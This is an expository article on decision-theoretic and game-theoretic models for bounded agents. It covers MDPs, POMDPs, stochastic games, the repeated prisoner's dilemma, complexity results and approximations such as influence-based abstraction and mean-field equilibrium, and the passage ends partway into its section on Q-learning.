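# How bounded agents represent multi-agent and long-horizon decisions: decision-theoretic and game-theoretic models

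## What the two kinds of model contain

A bounded agent is a decision maker, human or artificial, whose computation, memory or information is too limited to find the best available choice. Nearly every agent is bounded when the outcome depends on other agents or on events far in the future, because the possible courses of events multiply with each step and each participant. To act, the agent works on a smaller version of the problem, which economists, operations researchers and computer scientists describe in two main ways. In a decision-theoretic model, one agent maximises expected utility and represents everything else, including other agents, with probabilities. In a game-theoretic model, several agents choose, and the solution is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent gains by changing only its own. The two kinds of model can lead to opposite recommendations even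 when the opponent and the payoffs are the same.

### One agent and its world

The agent gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under that action, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, points out that this assumes the agent knows all its options, can rank them all, calculates without limit or error, and ignores mere changes of wording. The agent is uncertain about factors that matter to it but are beyond its control, such as the weather. It assigns probabilities to these factors and updates them by Bayes' rule when it learns something new. A decision-theoretic model of a social situation treats another person's choice as one of these factors.

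Decisions that unfold over time need more structure. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the standard formulation. A Markov decision process (MDP) has four parts:

- a set of states S, where a state is the condition of the world at one moment;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
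- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate payoff.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that earlier history adds nothing to a forecast made from the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation the agent can distinguish.

The agent also needs a way to add up rewards over time. It can fix a horizon, the number of future steps it considers, and maximise the sum of rewards over those steps. Or it can look ahead indefinitely and multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. γ can also be read as the probability that the process continues for another step. The choice between a fixed horizon and discounting affects the form of the best policy. An agent that knows which step is the last generally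 behaves differently as it approaches that step. An agent that discounts over an indefinite future always has the same length of future ahead of it, so a single unchanging policy can be optimal.

The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there if it acts optimally. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ], summing over s′

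In words, the value of a state is the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value that any available action gives. One way to solve the equation is to set the future values to zero at first and then apply the equation repeatedly. Each pass lengthens the horizon by one step.

All of this supposes that the agent can see the state. Kaelbling and her co-authors begin instead with a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes take a corridor for a corner. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent now keeps a belief b, a probability for every state, and revises it after each step:

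b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b), summing over s

The sum carries the old belief forward through the action, the factor O gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add to 1. In the paper's example, four squares lie in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts with probability 1/3 on each of those three and tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If it then does not see the goal, its belief over the four squares becomes 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. If it tries east again and still does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so the fourth square is now the most likely even though both observations were the same.

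A correctly computed belief holds everything in the past that bears on the present state. The agent can therefore treat the belief as if it were the state, and the Bellman equation carries over:

V(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ], summing over s and then over o

Here b′ is the revised belief after a and o. Asking for directions needs no special treatment in this scheme. It is worth doing if the better beliefs that follow justify the delay. The drawback is that even a world with four states has infinitely many possible beliefs.

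### Several agents who choose

Lloyd Shapley introduced the stochastic game in the early 1950s. It keeps the states of an MDP but gives each player its own actions and reward function. The next state and each player's reward depend on the actions of all the players together. A stochastic game with only one player is an MDP, and one with only one state is a repeated game, in which the same players repeatedly face the same situation. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss, and general-sum if their interests partly coincide.

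A policy in an MDP has a definite value. In a game it has none until somebody specifies what the others do. Suppose player 2 follows a fixed policy π₂, which gives the probability of each action a₂ in each state. Player 1 can then average player 2 out of the problem:

T₁(s, a₁, s′) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) T(s, a₁, a₂, s′), summing over a₂

The same averaging turns player 1's reward into a function of the state and its own action. The result is an ordinary MDP, and an optimal policy for it is a best response, meaning a policy with the highest expected payoff against the given policies of the others. Shoham (2008) calls finding a best response the quintessential single-agent optimisation problem, and adds that an "optimal policy" is no longer meaningful once the other players are also choosing their policies.

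Instead of a single optimal policy, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one per player, each a best response to the rest. A discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions always has at least one, though players may have to randomise. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches greedy policy improvement to best response, and the fixed point of the Bellman equation to Nash equilibrium. The parallel is useful but limited, because a discounted MDP has exactly one optimal value function, while a game can have many equilibria with very different payoffs.

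### One example, written twice

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each entry gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the other player does, yet both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the game is repeated, the column player might use tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the row player's previous move.

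As a single-agent problem this is tiny. The state is the move that the opponent is about to make, so the row player's action today is the state tomorrow. The Bellman equation has two lines:

V(C) = max { 3 + γV(C), 5 + γV(D) }

V(D) = max { 0 + γV(C), 1 + γV(D) }

In each line, the left-hand option is to cooperate and the right-hand option is to defect. Which is better depends on γ. The same method works for many strategies besides tit-for-tat. Rubinstein represents strategies as machines with finitely many internal states, an action for each state and a rule for moving between states. Tit-for-tat, for example, needs two states. Rubinstein shows that a best response to any such machine solves a Bellman-type problem over the machine's states.

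Those two lines include neither the opponent's payoffs nor any reason it might have for copying. The same equations would describe an owner who decides each week whether to service a pump. The owner gains most by skipping the service right after a week of care, and gains little from a neglected pump whatever they do that week. The model cannot represent an opponent that might get bored, retaliate for longer, or work out the row player's strategy, unless the modeller adds states by hand.

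As a game, the example has one state, two players and the full table of payoffs. A strategy gives an action after every possible history. It is an equilibrium for both players to always defect at any γ, since neither gains by cooperating alone. If γ is high enough, they can also sustain cooperation with the "grim" strategy, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ) to each player, while the best deviation yields 5 once and 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Both playing grim is therefore an equilibrium when γ is at least 1/2. The folk theorems generalize this result, showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain a huge range of outcomes.

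Moving from the decision model to the game therefore adds the opponent's motives but drops the opponent's policy. The payoff table doesn't single out tit-for-tat or determine which of the many equilibria the players will reach. Rubinstein criticizes the usual solution concepts for tacitly assuming that individuals already know the prevailing equilibrium, when working out what environment they are in may be most of the task.

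The two descriptions can give very different results when the last round is known. Over ten rounds without discounting, the best plan against a true tit-for-tat player is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. In the game, the only equilibrium outcome is ten rounds of mutual defection, which earns each player 10 points. Both calculations are correct, but only the first assumes that the opponent will keep copying when it also knows which round is last.

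### What "bounded" means

Herbert Simon, who began the study of bounded rationality, distinguished two standards of rationality in *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality* (1976). Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals under the given constraints, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Judging procedural rationality therefore requires knowing how the agent reached its decision. A chess player who thinks sensibly for five minutes but misses a forced win in thirty moves fails the substantive standard but may well meet the procedural one.

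The formal models handle some limits on agents much better than others. A POMDP models limited information, but solving one exactly assumes unlimited computing power. Rubinstein's machines model limited memory as a limited number of internal states. A finite machine cannot, for example, cooperate once and defect once, then cooperate once and defect twice, and so on with ever longer runs of defection, because it would have to count without end. Yet when Rubinstein lets players trade off payoff against the size of their machine, they choose the machine optimally, and he grants that this problem is in some sense harder than the one in the ordinary repeated game. Limited computation is the hardest limit to model this way, because an agent that worked out the best way to reduce its thinking would need more thought than it saved.

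Simon doubted that game theory could be repaired on this point. In a letter that Rubinstein prints at the end of his book, he wrote that rationality became "irremediably ill-defined" once players could outguess one another, and that only evidence about actual reasoning would show which models were worth building. Rubinstein answered that he builds models to clarify the logic of concepts, not to make predictions. That is a fair reply for a theorist, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a particular agent will do.

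### Three questions about one agent

Saying that an agent "uses" a decision-theoretic or game-theoretic model can mean that its designer had that model in mind, that the model predicts the agent's behaviour better than the alternatives, or that the agent itself carries out the computation the model describes. People confuse these claims, though evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

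Shoham reports that almost none of the programs entered in the trading agent competition, a contest between automated traders, were designed using Nash equilibrium. The same was true of chess and checkers programs, whose designers concentrated on search and heuristics. There were exceptions, including a top-scoring poker program that computed equilibria of a simplified game. But this does not settle how well equilibrium predicts the moves of programs that do not compute it. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy secures the best guaranteed result against any opponent, and a strong enough search program may come close to such a strategy even if nobody programmed it to compute one.

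A model can also predict an agent's choices without representing how the agent computes them. Rubinstein describes a shopper who always spends a fixed fraction α of the budget on one good and the rest on another. These are exactly the purchases that maximise the utility function x₁^α x₂^(1−α), where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities bought. A utility model would therefore predict the shopper's purchases perfectly, even though the shopper only calculated a percentage of the budget.

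Some shortcuts can be detected from behaviour alone. For example, a person might prefer b to a and a to c, but save effort by looking only at the first and last items on an alphabetical list. Offered a and b, this person picks b. Offered a, b and c, the same person never looks at b and picks a. No fixed ranking of the three options produces both choices, so they rule out the maximising model.

In the running example, the agent's behavior doesn't show which model it contains, if any. Suppose it has cooperated with a tit-for-tat opponent for a thousand rounds. It may be solving the two-line Bellman equation, playing its half of a grim equilibrium, copying its opponent, or cooperating unconditionally with no model of anything. A stray defection by the opponent would identify two of these agents, because the grim player would defect from then on and the copier would defect in the next round.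 The other two would keep cooperating, since a solver patient enough to cooperate for a thousand rounds also does best to win back a tit-for-tat player who is about to defect. Telling them which round is the last would separate those two, because the solver would defect in it. Neither test occurs in the example, because tit-for-tat never defects first and nobody has announced a last round.

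## Why exact solutions are out of reach

Solving either kind of model exactly soon takes more computation than any agent has, and counting policies gives a first idea of why. Suppose an agent has three possible actions and receives one of two observations between one action and the next. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues let such an agent's policy depend on the whole sequence of observations so far. If the agent acts three times, there are seven such sequences: the empty one before its first action, two with a single observation and four with two. That makes 3^7 = 2,187 deterministic policies (those that never randomise). If it acts five times, there are 31 sequences and 3^31 policies, or about 6.2 × 10^14. Adding a second, identical agent squares the number, because each policy for one agent can be paired with any policy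 for the other. A computer that evaluated a billion policies a second would need about a week for the single agent and about 12 trillion years for the pair.

A planner doesn't have to try every policy, though. Complexity theory studies how fast the work must grow with the size of the problem when the planner uses the best possible method, and this growth differs greatly between problems that look alike.

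### The complexity classes

Theorists usually turn an optimisation problem into a yes-or-no question, such as whether some policy earns at least K. Finding the best policy can be no easier than answering that. They then sort the questions into classes:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Computer scientists generally treat these as tractable.
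- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may take much longer.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, for example 2^n steps for an input of size n.
- NEXP is the counterpart of NP on a larger scale. The proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time.
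- PPAD contains certain search problems in which a solution always exists and the difficulty lies in finding it.

Each of the first five classes includes the one listed before it. Most theorists believe each is also strictly larger than the last, but they have proved little of this. They have proved that P is smaller than EXP, and therefore smaller than NEXP. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

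| Problem | Form of the input | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state (MDP) | Table of states | P-complete |
| One agent with partial observations (POMDP), finite horizon | Table of states | PSPACE-complete |
| The same agent, infinite horizon | Table of states | Undecidable |
| Team with one goal and private observations, finite horizon | Table of states | NEXP-complete |
| Two competing teams with private observations, finite horizon | Table of states | Complete for NEXP^NP |
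| Two-player zero-sum game with one move each | Payoff table | P |
| The same kind of game | Logical formula | EXP-complete |
| Two-player general-sum game, any Nash equilibrium | Payoff table | PPAD-complete |

### One agent with an uncertain world

Some planning problems are in NP because a proposed plan can be checked quickly. For example, anyone can check that a set of items is worth at least K and fits within a bag's weight limit by adding up the values and the weights. Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Competition adds complexity*, describe a similar problem with uncertainty, in which an agent follows a stationary policy, responding only to its current observation. Such a policy fits into a small table, and a computer can work out its expected reward in polynomial time. Deciding whether a good enough stationary policy exists for a POMDP is NP-complete.

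A policy that depends on the whole history is usually too long to write down, since the number of possible histories doubles with every step in the example above. A planner can still find the value of the best such policy without writing it out, by going through the possible courses of events one at a time, averaging over observations and choosing the best action at each step. With five actions to take, there are 3^5 × 2^4 = 3,888 courses of events, compared with 6.2 × 10^14 policies. This works because a single agent can compute its belief after one sequence of observations and choose its best continuation from there, regardless of what it would have done after a different sequence.

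This search needs little memory, so the problem is in PSPACE, but it takes exponential time. With twenty actions there are about 1.8 × 10^15 possible courses of events. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proves that finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm that solved every case would show that P equals PSPACE. When the agent can see the state, the problem is only P-complete.

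Planning without a fixed horizon is harder still. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, recounts a proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the yes-or-no question correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* adds that, without discounting, even approximating the answer is impossible in general. Discounting helps by limiting how much the distant future can contribute. If rewards never exceed 1 per step and γ = 0.9, everything after the first hundred steps adds less than 0.0003 to the total. The planner can ignore those later steps, but it must still solve a hundred-step POMDP.

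Even a good approximation can be hard to guarantee in a reasonable time. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, a polynomial-time algorithm that always comes within a fixed factor or a fixed amount of the best policy either does not exist or would mean that complexity classes most theorists think are different are the same.

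### Teammates who cannot talk

Bernstein and his co-authors study teams whose members share one reward function but receive separate observations, such as robots playing football with a poor radio link. The single agent's shortcut fails for these teams because what a robot should do after a given sequence of observations depends on what its teammate will do, which depends on what the teammate observed. The planner can't settle one history at a time and has to compare whole pairs of policies, because the choices for all the histories depend on each other.

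Bernstein and colleagues prove that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the horizon is shorter than the number of states, and at least as hard without that restriction. They start from a tiling puzzle known to be NEXP-complete. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill a square grid of a given size, following rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Since the size is written as a number, a few digits can describe a very large grid.

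In the team version of the puzzle, the environment picks two squares at random, tells each agent about one of them, and asks each for a tile. The agents are penalised if they give different tiles for the same square, or tiles that break the puzzle's rules for neighbouring squares. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the whole grid. A perfect joint policy therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Allen points out that the proof fails if one agent learns both squares, because that agent could then invent two answers that fit each other without a valid tiling of the grid.

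P is provably smaller than NEXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for these teams. The same claim for POMDPs is well supported but unproven. Particular teams can be much easier to plan for. Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* identifies cooperative problems ranging in complexity from NEXP down to P, depending for example on whether one agent's actions affect what happens to another. If everything each agent observes becomes public, the team's problem reduces to a single-agent POMDP. But Goldman and Zilberstein find that merely allowing some communication leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class they consider.

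### Opponents

Board games such as Reversi have no hidden information. To find out whether one side can force a win, a program can examine one course of play at a time, taking the best result for that side at its own moves and the worst at the opponent's. If the length of play grows only polynomially with the size of the board, the search needs only polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE.

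When agents have private observations, competition adds a further search to the team problem. Goldsmith and Mundhenk ask whether one team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward whatever the other team does. A proof of "yes" has to contain the first team's policies, which may be exponentially long, and checking them requires a search through the second team's replies. They show that the problem is complete for NEXP^NP, the class that extends NEXP with answers to NP questions in a single step. Their proof needs at least two agents on each team.

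This question arguably gives too much weight to spite, since it includes even opposing teams that would ruin themselves to hurt their rival. Allen therefore asks for policies that do well whenever the opposing team also does well. This problem is in the same complexity class, so ruling out self-destructive opponents evidently doesn't make planning easier in the worst case. Here the result holds for teams of any size.

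### Finding an equilibrium

Linear programming can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, given its payoff table, in polynomial time. For general-sum games, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Every finite game has an equilibrium, but the proof gives no quick way to find one.

*On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Deng, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) explains PPAD through a problem called End of the Line. The problem has 2^n points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, so the points form separate paths and loops. One given point has an arrow out and none in, so it starts a path. That path must stop somewhere, so there is at least one other endpoint, and the task is to find any endpoint other than the given one. A small circuit computes each point's neighbours, but following the path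 may take exponentially many steps.

The paper applies this to Markov perfect equilibria, in which each player's policy depends only on the current state and is a best response from every state. Deng and colleagues define a function that adjusts a set of policies. For each player, state and action, it computes the player's gain from switching to that action, adds any positive gain to the action's probability, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The policies form an equilibrium exactly when the function leaves them unchanged. Finding policies that it leaves almost unchanged reduces to End of the Line, so Deng and colleagues conclude that computing an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete. The equilibrium problem for a game with many states and a long horizon is therefore in the same complexity class as the problem for a single-round game with a payoff table.

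*On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) shows that computing approximate equilibria in stationary policies is PPAD-hard even in two-player stochastic games with perfect information, where players take turns. The exact problem is in PPAD, while the complexity for three or more players remains open.

Players often want a good equilibrium, which is harder to find than an arbitrary one. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, turn any logical formula with n variables into a two-player game. Each way of making the formula true corresponds to an equilibrium in which both players get a payoff of n − 1. The game has just one other equilibrium, in which their payoffs are close to zero. That equilibrium is easy to find, but determining whether a better one exists means determining whether the formula can be made true, which is an NP-complete problem.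 Unless P equals NP, no efficient method always finds an equilibrium with even approximately the highest total payoff.

### Does an opponent call for a different kind of thinking?

Decision-theoretic models correspond only roughly to NP, and zero-sum games only roughly to PSPACE. In a decision-theoretic problem, the question is whether there exists a plan that reaches some target, and NP problems have the same single "there exists." In a game, the question is whether there exists a first move such that, for every reply, there exists a second move, and so on, until the player wins. PSPACE problems have the same alternation between "there exists" and "for every."

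Having an opponent would also change how an agent thinks. An agent growing crops has no opponent, so it can plan far ahead and do whatever looks best on average. An agent guarding a border can rely on its plans only while its opponent is unable to interfere, so it has to react quickly and check every plan for weaknesses.

The logical half of the argument is weak. If coin tosses replace the opponent's replies, nobody is working against the player, but deciding whether the player can win with a probability of at least one half is still PSPACE-complete. NP fits only decision problems with a short plan whose expected utility is quick to compute. Even then, the plan proves only that the agent can reach an expected utility of K, not that K is the maximum, although a planner with a fast method for NP problems could approach the maximum by adjusting K.

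Hidden information causes more problems for the analogy. The teams that Bernstein and his co-authors study share a single goal and have no opponent, but their problem is NEXP-complete, so it is at least as hard as Reversi and is believed to be harder. Solving a zero-sum game with a payoff table, however, is in P, which makes it easier than packing the bag. An opponent whose replies the player can predict exactly, such as one playing tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, adds no alternation.

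The remaining distinction is between plans that an agent can fix in advance and plans that must branch as events unfold. Opponents create branches, but so do chance and late information. Opponents differ from chance in a way that matters for psychology, because they look for the branch that hurts the agent most. A farmer can often ignore a very unlikely frost, but if a border guard ignores an unlikely route, a smuggler who knows that nobody watches it may use it. That is a good reason to think differently about opponents, but it doesn't put planning against them in a different complexity class from planning under chance.

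### The same game in a shorter description

Zero-sum games look easy to solve when written as payoff tables, partly because the tables are so long. Complexity theory measures an algorithm's running time relative to the size of its input, and a payoff table lists every strategy. If each player sets twenty on-off switches, each has 2^20 strategies, and the table has about a trillion entries. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of that table is little use to a player who knows the game as a short list of rules.

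In *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games*, Ianovski (2016) studies games in which each player sets some true-or-false variables and a logical formula determines who wins. Deciding whether the value of a two-player zero-sum game of this kind exceeds a given threshold is EXP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the length of the formulas. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that computing a single agent's optimal policy in polynomial time is also provably impossible when the description of the system is very succinct.

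The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 5^10 = 9,765,625 joint actions, even if they all see the state and share a goal. An algorithm that is polynomial in the number of joint actions can therefore still be exponential in the number of agents. Results for compact descriptions are usually the relevant ones for a bounded agent, because an agent that plays chess, for example, remembers the rules rather than a list of all positions.

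### What hardness implies about an agent's representation

These results rule out a general method that solves every large instance exactly and quickly. This is proven unconditionally for cooperative teams and compact zero-sum games, but for POMDPs and Nash equilibria it depends on standard assumptions about complexity classes. Conitzer and Sandholm note that when players move towards an equilibrium by simple learning rules, they together act as an algorithm for finding it, so if no efficient algorithm exists, they can't always reach it quickly. They grant that human brains might in principle compute more powerfully than ordinary computers, but the rest of their argument doesn't depend on how sophisticated the players are.

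We can infer much less from these results about any particular problem. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for finding a Nash equilibrium, takes exponential time on some games. So do newer methods that guess which actions the players use, but Conitzer and Sandholm report that these are often fast in practice. A worst-case theorem therefore can't show that an agent failed to compute an equilibrium in the game it played.

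A decision-theoretic model can take less computation than a game-theoretic one. If a player already has a forecast of what the others will do, it can find a best response in a payoff table by comparing the average payoff of each action, while finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. But the player must first obtain that forecast, and modelling the others as planners who in turn model the player also takes a lot of computation. A lone agent with a POMDP may even face a harder problem than two opponents with a payoff table. The results therefore do not show that an agent with limited computation will prefer a decision-theoretic model.

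Limits on memory have a clearer effect. Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that a team's planning problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete when its members respond only to their latest observations. For a single agent, *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* finds that restricting the search to policies with small representations lowers the problem from PSPACE-complete to complete for NP^PP, a class within PSPACE. Simpler policies may earn less reward, but there are fewer of them to search. The search remains hard in the worst case, so the agent may also have to shorten its horizon, merge similar states, or accept an answer with no guarantee. Complexity theory doesn't determine which it will do, and two agents with the same computing power may simplify the same problem in quite different ways.

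## Treating other agents as part of the environment

A planner can simplify a problem with several agents by giving each of the others a rule for how it will act, including those rules in its model of the environment, and solving the single-agent problem that remains. *How do you plan if there are other agents*, a talk by Nau on automated planning, describes this as encoding the others' actions as outcomes of one's own. Suppose two people meet in a narrow hallway and one of them, the planner, steps to the right. If the planner assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the other person stepping left or right, the planner's step becomes an action with two possible outcomes, much like a step on a slippery floor.

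### From a game to a single-agent problem

The planner either knows the other agents' policies or estimates them. If player 2 responds only to the current state, averaging out its actions leaves an ordinary MDP. Most opponents also respond to things they remember, so the state has to include player 2's memory, m:

T₁((s, m), a₁, (s′, m′)) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s, m) T(s, a₁, a₂, s′) M(m′ | m, a₁, a₂, s′), summing over a₂

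M is the probability that player 2's memory changes from m to m′. Player 1 averages its rewards in the same way.

*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) works out the general case, in which m is everything that player 2 has done and observed so far. Player 1 usually can't see this, so it faces a POMDP and keeps a joint belief about the world and player 2's history. Solving the POMDP gives an exact best response. The other agents' policies can be of any kind, including learning algorithms, because a learning algorithm is itself a fixed rule for turning a history into an action.

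The planner no longer has to search for an equilibrium, but its problem may still be huge. If player 2 has three actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about 60 million (6^10) possible histories after ten steps. Oliehoek and his co-authors compare reasoning about all of them to carrying a table with somebody while thinking about the inner workings of their brain and every image they see.

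Each additional agent also multiplies the possible outcomes of an action. Nau describes a hunter chasing k prey on a grid. Each prey can move in four directions or wait, so each of the hunter's actions has up to 5^k outcomes. One planning program took about 2 seconds to find a policy for a single prey on a 13 × 13 grid, but more than 35 minutes for six prey on a 4 × 4 grid. The program listed the prey's possible moves without assigning them probabilities, but adding probabilities doesn't change the number of outcomes. Nau's remedy is for the hunter to ignore all but one prey until it has caught that one. This leaves at most five outcomes per action, but the hunter can no longer plan for where the other prey will be in the meantime.

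### A missing variable in the prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the simplest forecast is that the opponent cooperates with a fixed probability p in every round. Defecting then earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p on average, while cooperating earns 3p. Defecting is better for every value of p, so an agent with this model always defects.

Suppose the opponent actually plays tit-for-tat and is about to cooperate. An agent whose state includes its own last move can calculate what different policies would earn at γ = 0.9:

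| Policy | Payoffs by round | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 30 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 26.3 |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 14 |

Checking the Bellman equation confirms that no policy does better than always cooperating. The agent with the fixed-probability model gets less than half as much, even though both agents maximise expected utility. It does worse because its model leaves out the agent's own last move, which is the only thing tit-for-tat responds to.

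Adding that variable doesn't always lead to cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting is best if γ is below 1/4, alternating is best between 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperating is best above 2/3.

More data won't fix the simpler model either. Suppose the agent always defects and estimates p by counting how often its opponent cooperates. A tit-for-tat opponent will cooperate in the first round and defect in every later one. After a hundred rounds the estimate is 0.01, which is almost exactly right as long as the agent keeps defecting. Because the agent never cooperates, it never learns that the opponent would have cooperated in return.

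Au and Nau's program DBS uses the richer state. It uses the opponent's recent behaviour to estimate four probabilities that the opponent will cooperate, one for each combination of the two players' last moves. It then treats the next 60 rounds as an MDP, solves it by dynamic programming, and makes the move with the higher expected utility.

DBS competed in a 165-program tournament in which noise randomly switched some moves between cooperation and defection. One such switch can make two tit-for-tat players retaliate against each other for many rounds. DBS therefore treats a move to which it had assigned zero probability as noise at first, and re-estimates the probabilities only if such moves continue.

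DBS dominated the top ten places, according to Nau. The two programs that scored higher each had a team of accomplices, which recognised their master by a pre-arranged sequence of moves and then cooperated while the master defected. A decision-theoretic model can evidently do very well in a game, but the repeated prisoner's dilemma suited this one because programs that play it often behave deterministically, which makes them easy to predict. Nau cautions that building such models is much harder in more complex environments.

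### Keeping only the influence of others

DBS needs just four probabilities because its opponent affects it only by choosing one of two moves in each round. Oliehoek and colleagues extend this idea to larger problems with a method called influence-based abstraction. In their example, a waiter may need to know how long the food will take, but not how the cook prepares it.

The agent models only some of the variables that describe the world, x, which must include everything that directly affects its rewards and observations. Other variables and other agents' actions may act on x from outside, and the method calls these the influence sources, y. To predict them, the agent remembers d, the part of its own local history that carries information about y. The local model then has the transition probabilities

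Pr(x′ | x, d, a) = Σ I(y | d) T(x′ | x, y, a), summing over y

I(y | d) is the probability of y given d when the other agents follow their policies, so the formula is another average over what others might do. Oliehoek and his co-authors prove that the best policy in this local model, which leaves out the rest of the world, is an exact best response in the full problem.

*Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek, 2020) illustrates this with a rover exploring a planet. The rover incurs a penalty whenever it fails to step forward, and a satellite sometimes sends it a route plan that makes a successful step more likely. The satellite's decisions depend on its battery and perhaps on other rovers it serves. The rover needs only the probability that a plan will arrive next, which it can work out from when earlier plans arrived. Against tit-for-tat, *d*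 is the agent's own last move, and *I* gives probability 1 to the opponent copying it.

Unfortunately, d usually grows with every step. The rover's record gains one yes-or-no entry each time, so after twenty steps it has about a million possible values, each with its own probabilities. Congeduti and her co-authors therefore learn an approximation. They simulate the whole system, train a predictor such as a neural network to estimate y from d, and then solve the local model using its predictions. The resulting policy falls short of the true best response by at most

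2h²|R|ε

where h is the horizon and |R| is the largest absolute reward in a single step. The error ε is found by adding up the absolute errors in the predicted probabilities for each history and taking the largest total.

With rewards between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 over ten steps, where the best and worst possible totals differ by 20. Over a hundred steps the bound is 200, which equals the full range of possible totals, so it guarantees nothing. Since ε is the largest error over all histories, it also covers histories that rarely or never came up in the simulations. An agent that behaves differently once it has solved the local model may reach those histories.

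### Replacing a crowd with an average

An agent among many similar agents can model the others through a summary of the population instead of tracking each one. If only the number of agents taking each action matters, ten agents with five actions each have 1,001 possible sets of counts, compared with nearly ten million joint actions. Mean-field models go further and keep only the fraction of the population in each state or taking each action. They assume that the population is large enough for random differences between individuals to average out, and that no single agent noticeably changes the fractions.

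Suppose 1,000 commuters choose between a back road that always takes 35 minutes and a highway that takes 20 + 20x minutes, where x is the fraction of commuters on the highway. One commuter changes the highway time by only about a second, so each can treat x as a fact about the environment. But if everyone expects x to be 0.6, they expect the highway to take 32 minutes, so they all take it and the drive takes 40 minutes. If they all expect the same traffic the next day, they will all take the back road and leave the highway empty.

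A mean-field equilibrium therefore also requires the forecast to be correct when everyone acts on it. In this example, x must be 0.75, so that both routes take 35 minutes. Each commuter still solves a single-agent problem, but the model is game-theoretic because the commuters' choices must be consistent with one another.

Oblivious equilibrium applies a similar idea to industries with many firms. Each firm bases its strategy on its own state, such as its capacity, and on the industry's long-run average state, but not on what particular rivals are currently doing.

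Both approximations get worse in small populations. If each commuter takes the highway with probability 0.75, the standard deviation of x is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 commuters and about 14 points with ten. They can also fail in a large population if a few members matter much more than the rest. For example, an expansion by a dominant firm won't average out.

### Learning while the others learn

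An independent learner does without an explicit forecast. It treats the other agents as part of the environment and learns by trial and error which actions pay. The standard example is Q-learning, in which the learner keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. The entry estimates the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step the learner updates one entry:

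Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ], taking the maximum over a′

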